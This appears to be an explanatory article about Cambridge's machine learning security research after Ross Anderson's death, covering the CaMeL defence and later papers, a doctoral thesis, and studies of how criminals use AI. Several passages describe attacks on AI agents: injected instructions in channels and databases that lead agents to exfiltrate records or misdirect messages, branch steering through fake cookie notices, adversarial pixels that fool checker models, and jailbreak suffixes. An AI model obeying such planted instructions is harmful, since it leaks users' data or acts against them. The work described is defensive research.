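Anderson's later work contains plenty of evidence for this objection, with examples of attacks that didn't require calculating gradients. In the textbook, he wrote that the main threat to cars was ordinary theft. In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones around Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam wherever he went. Airline ticket fraudsters beat automatic checks by buying a harmless-looking ticket and changing it to a riskier route just before departure. Anderson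 and Shumailov note that people angry at robots had slashed the tyres of self-driving cars, thrown rocks at them and smeared sauce on the sensors of security robots.

Surveys of online crime support the same conclusion. Anderson told Mori in March 2024 that his team had measured the cost of cybercrime in 2010 and 2017 and found that the pattern had hardly changed, although people had moved from laptops to phones and companies had moved their data to the cloud. He concluded that law and economics influenced crime more than technology did. He also said that large language models did not yet seem to be making attack or defence easier, though AI has advanced a great deal since then. He expected mostly gradual changes but thought a radical one was possible.

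But some attackers aren't after easy money. Anderson's reasonable worst case for cars was a government or activist group causing thousands of crashes at once. Manufacturers can't wait for evidence that somebody has done this. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over its mobile phone connection while a journalist, who had volunteered, was inside. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software, which cost it more than $1 billion.

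Criminals can also change their methods quickly once a new one makes money. Anderson's example was ransomware, which grew rapidly after bitcoin made ransoms practical to collect. There is now an example related to the Cambridge work on text encoding too, as phishers have adopted invisible characters to get past email filters.

The objection therefore applies more to data ordering, which requires access to the developer's own systems, than to hidden characters, which are easy to use and need no special access. Attacks like data ordering can still matter to a government or a company facing a determined opponent, but they are a poor guide to what most organisations should fix first.

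### Whose intentions matter?

Almost all of the group's attacks assume that the danger comes from people. Even in the robots paper, about machines that push pedestrians around, Anderson and Shumailov wrote that a robot's intent is "in some sense that of the programmer". They expected companies and governments to run most robots, and they looked to the law, bad publicity and social norms to restrain the owners.

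Alignment research instead studies what a model aims at and whether that matches what its makers want. "The Taboo Trap", for example, did not test whether its alarm could detect a model that pursues the wrong goal on ordinary inputs.

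## What became of the machine learning work after Ross Anderson's death?

Most of the machine learning research has moved out of the security group. It continues under Robert Mullins in another part of the Computer Laboratory, and at a company where Ilia Shumailov and Yiren Zhao now work. Much of the newer research is about protecting AI agents from hidden instructions. The security group's academics work mainly on cybercrime, secure processors, side channels and distributed systems, though its cybercrime researchers have also studied how criminals use AI.

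### Forced retirement and a posthumous paper

Cambridge required its academics to retire after they reached 67. Anderson campaigned against the rule. He also prepared for it in 2021 by taking a part-time professorship at the University of Edinburgh, which had no such rule, according to Stajano in *Rossfest Festschrift*. Cambridge made him retire in September 2023, which Anderson called unlawful age discrimination. He then held a 20 percent post at Edinburgh and, "officially", another at Cambridge, but his real workload was larger. In 2023–24 he was teaching three courses at Cambridge and one at Edinburgh, and he was advising seven research students. They included Nicholas Boucher, Eleanor Clifford, who had led the work on ImpNet, and David Khachaturov, the first author of *Markpainting*.

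Anderson died unexpectedly at home on 28 March 2024, and *Nature* published the model-collapse paper that July. The Laboratory held a memorial symposium on 25 March 2025, and more than 170 people registered. Shumailov, by then at Google DeepMind, helped to organise it, and his employer was one of the sponsors. None of the 18 articles in the memorial volume has machine learning or AI in its title. Their subjects include steganography, ransomware and medical records, which Anderson had worked on for much longer than on machine learning.

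### Who works on security at Cambridge now?

The table gives each academic's main interests and number of research students, as shown on the University of Cambridge's *Security Group* page in November 2026.

| Academic | Main interests listed | Research students |
|---|---|---|
| Alastair Beresford | Mobile computing, privacy | 3 |
| Alice Hutchings | Cybercrime, underground markets | 5 |
| Martin Kleppmann | Distributed systems, collaboration software | 2 |
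| Markus Kuhn | Hardware, signal processing | 1 |
| Simon Moore | Processor design | 0 |
| Larry Paulson | Checking protocols with formal logic | 0 |
| Frank Stajano | Human factors, authentication | 0 |
| Robert Watson | Operating systems, processor security | 6 |

No academic lists machine learning as a topic, and no student lists machine learning security. One student works on detecting hate speech, and several list no topic.

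The group's page isn't fully up to date. Paulson retired on 30 September 2024 and is now an emeritus professor, according to the University of Cambridge's *Annual Report 2023-24*. But Kleppmann's staff page lists much the same interests as the group's page, and the department's recent appointments don't suggest that it has a new specialist in attacks on machine learning.

In October 2022 the department was hiring six academics, including one in security or privacy (Light Blue Touchpaper, *Assistant/Associate Professor in Security and Privacy*). A notice carried by the International Association for Cryptologic Research on 24 October listed machine learning among 12 suitable topics (IACR, 2022). Kleppmann apparently got the job. The University of Cambridge announced in August 2023 that he would become Associate Professor in Computer Security and Privacy, and he started in January 2024. The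 department had therefore chosen him before Anderson retired, not as a replacement after Anderson's death.

Later permanent posts were in other subjects. In September 2024 the department advertised one in human-computer interaction and one in wearable computing. It chose Katie Seaborn and Dong Ma, who were due to start in early 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Annual Report 2024-25*. In November 2025 it advertised a post in algorithms and complexity, though exceptional candidates from other areas could apply. A security job advertised in February 2026 was for a software engineer on the CHERI secure-processor project, funded for 12 months. In June 2026 the university announced that a former student, Mark Hayter, was endowing a professorship, but the department's news that summer included no new security appointment.

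This doesn't necessarily mean that the department decided against machine learning security. The department has fewer permanent academics than any other computer science department in the Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities. Its staff wanted to add about two posts a year for five years, but money and space were short. Security remains one of its strengths, and the CHERI team won two awards in 2025 from the IEEE, an international engineering association.

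### What did his death change?

The team had begun to scatter while Anderson was alive. Shumailov had moved to Oxford, Nicolas Papernot was in Toronto, and Zhao also left, for Imperial College London. Anderson's post at Cambridge had shrunk to a fifth of full time. Even if he had lived, Cambridge would probably have done less of this research than in 2021.

Anderson's death ended his chance to continue the machine learning work at Edinburgh, where he could have kept his post and supervised new students. It also left the Cambridge group without an academic who regularly worked on machine learning attacks, as none of the others had frequently co-written the papers. Anderson had connected the machine learning researchers with people who studied fraud, hardware and economics, and Stajano recalls him constantly dropping in on students with new ideas. This role is harder to replace than formal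 supervision, but the effect of its loss on later research is impossible to measure.

### Mullins and the last students

Mullins had been a co-author since the first papers on neural networks. He and Anderson supervised Khachaturov's doctoral thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security*, which Khachaturov completed in December 2025.

One part of the thesis shows that people can fool leading image classifiers with simple markers they make by hand. This is closer to how real vandals and thieves behave than an attack that requires computing gradients. Khachaturov also showed that changes to a sound recording too small for a listener to notice can make a model that accepts speech break its safety rules.

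Another part of the work is about predicting which models are easy to fool. Khachaturov used effective dimensionality, an information-theoretic measure of a network's complexity. Models with lower values resisted adversarial attacks better. This correlation could help an engineer choose between models, but it doesn't prove that simplifying a particular model would protect it.

The thesis also covers defences and policy:

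- **Watermarks.** Some language models favour certain words so that software can recognise their output. In a long conversation, other participants start to copy those words. A detector could then mistake their text for the model's.
- **Filtering.** An attacker can add a string of text to the end of a request to make a model ignore its safety training. Khachaturov built a filter that removes such endings before the model reads them. *Bad Characters* had also recommended cleaning the input instead of changing the model.
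- **Anonymity.** Social media companies would verify the identity of people with large audiences, while ordinary users could keep their pseudonyms. The aim is to limit misinformation that AI produces on a large scale.

Khachaturov stayed in Cambridge as a Bye-Fellow of St Catharine's College. In early 2026 he gave an informal four-part course there, "Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools", according to his University of Cambridge staff page. The title recalls Anderson's advice to design secure systems around components that sometimes fail. Khachaturov is also lead AI security researcher at the company FrontierOne.

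Mullins has also worked with Hanna Foerster, whose earlier papers dealt with image protection and the poisoning of model reasoning. In 2026 the two worked on AI agents with Shumailov, Zhao and Papernot, who were collaborating with Mullins again. Members of the group now worked at Cambridge, at Toronto and in industry.

### Separating commands from data

At Google DeepMind, Shumailov worked with Edoardo Debenedetti and others on CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a defence against prompt injection that they published in 2025. Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions or try to filter the instructions out, but neither method guarantees protection. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that some model will be fooled, and it limits what that model can do.

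CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls tools such as email or a calendar.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. That model can't use tools. It can only return a value, such as a name or a date.
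4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before it calls a tool, it checks the labels against the developer's rules and refuses any call that breaks them.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison had proposed using two models. CaMeL's labels draw on research from the 1970s and 1980s into how information moves through a computer. CaMeL also fits Anderson's advice to secure the whole system.

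*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address, and sends that address the message "Meeting at 3pm". If an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to delete the user's files, nothing is deleted, because the program has no step that deletes files and the attacker can't add one. But the attacker can send the message to the wrong person by posting a false address for Bob. A rule that allows messages only to trusted addresses would stop this attack, but it would also block the legitimate message, because Bob's real address came from the same channel.

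CaMeL checks its rules during the task, so it may discover a problem only after doing a lot of work. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL will not notice until it reaches the disconnection. Nikolaou and colleagues, a team from Edinburgh and Norway, added a check that runs before the first step. Their software maps all the paths that the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it asks the planning model to fix the program. The rules can also cover a whole task, such as

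$$\text{Always}\big(\text{ticket open} \Rightarrow \text{Eventually}(\text{ticket closed})\big)$$

which requires the agent to close any incident report it opens. To keep the map finite, the software assumes that a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Some agents use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and they normally decide what to do after each look. CaMeL doesn't let the planning model see the screen, because a web page could contain hidden instructions. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore had the planner write a program in advance, with a branch for each situation it could predict.

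At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen. Another check then answers a fixed question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for the simpler tasks on which researchers had tested CaMeL before.

The table shows how many tasks the agents completed. For OpenCUA and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it includes only tasks that the unprotected agent had already completed. UI-TARS and OpenCUA are small open models, and a more powerful model wrote their plans.

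| Agent | Unprotected | Protected, one try | Protected, several tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, 339 tasks | 60 | 51 | 77 (three tries) |
| OpenCUA, 76 tasks | 76 | 22 | 48 (five tries) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks | 109 | 31 | 62 (five tries) |

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19 percent. For both figures, the protected agent had several tries at each task, and the task counted as complete if any of them worked. In practice, someone would have to recognise which tries had worked. The unprotected results appear to come from a single run. With one try, Claude kept only 28 percent of its successes under protection, and UI-TARS did slightly worse than without it. The protected system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

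An attacker still can't add steps to the plan but may be able to influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In another, they made small changes to an advertisement's pixels that misled the model analysing the screen. The altered advertisement is an adversarial example, the kind of attack the group had studied in 2018.

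They tried two extra defences: comparing the screen with the web page's code, and using a second model to check the first one's answer. The altered pixels got past the second model even when the researchers made it so cautious that it often raised false alarms. Checking the page's code exposed the fake cookie notice in one type of advertisement but not in another, and it was hard to get the second model to distinguish fake notices from real ones without making the agent less useful. The second model also raised the token cost to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent. CaMeL's separation is therefore useful against an attacker who wants to add an action, such as emailing a password, but much weaker against one who only wants the agent to click on the wrong thing.

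### When one agent gives orders to another

By October 2025 Shumailov was building a company to secure AI. In 2026 he and Zhao were publishing from the AI Sequrity Company. One of Shumailov's October 2025 papers extended CaMeL to groups of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a group can be insecure even if CaMeL protects every agent in it.

In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague, Julie. A coordinating agent gets the records from a database agent, summarises them and tells a third agent to send the summary. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The first two agents treat the records as untrusted data and stick to their plans. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its message to the third agent, which treats the whole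 message as a command from its user and sends the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that any group of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool can fail in this way if the agents can pass on what their tools return. Their solution splits each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which it doesn't. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

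They tested this on 949 attacks for each of five models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No protection | CaMeL for each agent | Messages protected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

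Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. The new messages stopped the few remaining attacks, all of which had passed from one agent to another, as in the Julie example. The two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9 percent average. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for it might succeed, and cite a large trial in which attackers beat every leading model.

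On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and protecting the messages lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and protecting the messages by another 0.85. A planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before the tool runs, so the researchers also had to add exact descriptions of what each tool returns. Models that are better at programming can do this more easily, which may be why the stronger models' success rates fell less.

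The tests did not use CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go. The results therefore show that attackers could not make the agents take new actions, but an attacker could still get a message sent to the wrong person by supplying a false address.

### What do criminals do with AI?

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, the part of the security group that collects records of online crime, has studied attackers rather than models. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for discussions of AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found relevant posts with software and read samples themselves.

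They considered two ways that AI might change cybercrime. In one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex, a single person buys software that does the work of a criminal gang. In the other, "vibercrime", chatbots help beginners write code, but the business of crime stays much the same. They found little evidence of serious disruption from either. People with programming skills used AI to check for errors and look up commands, as other programmers do. Beginners gained little, because they could already get ready-made tools that were easier to use than code from a chatbot. Many also joined forums for company and status, which hacking lessons from a chatbot don't provide.

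AI made more difference in crimes that already relied on automation, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. According to the University of Strathclyde, criminals had the most success using AI to hide patterns that defenders look for and to run social media bots. Most criminals used ordinary commercial products, and Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that the safety limits in these products were preventing some harm.

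The study draws on a theory Anderson helped develop, in which cybercriminals resemble the founders of small technology companies. A new criminal method needs a way to grow, and it can fail because of competition or tedious work such as dealing with customers and collecting money. Hughes and colleagues add that the underground rarely invents new technology and instead adapts what researchers and companies have already made. The phishers who adopted invisible characters in 2026 fit this description, since researchers had published the technique years earlier.

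The findings apply to the criminals who use these forums and channels, not to governments or the most organised gangs. People may also keep their most profitable methods to themselves. The paper appeared in March 2026, so it can't show what criminals have done with more recent models.

The Centre can repeat the study as long as it keeps collecting data. Collection has become harder because criminals increasingly use chat services, where messages may soon disappear. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports that the Centre has responded by gathering 14 million messages from 1,521 cybercrime channels. By then 473 researchers in 31 countries had signed agreements to use its data. The Centre still depended mainly on a European research grant, and the review recommended finding long-term funding to maintain the collection.
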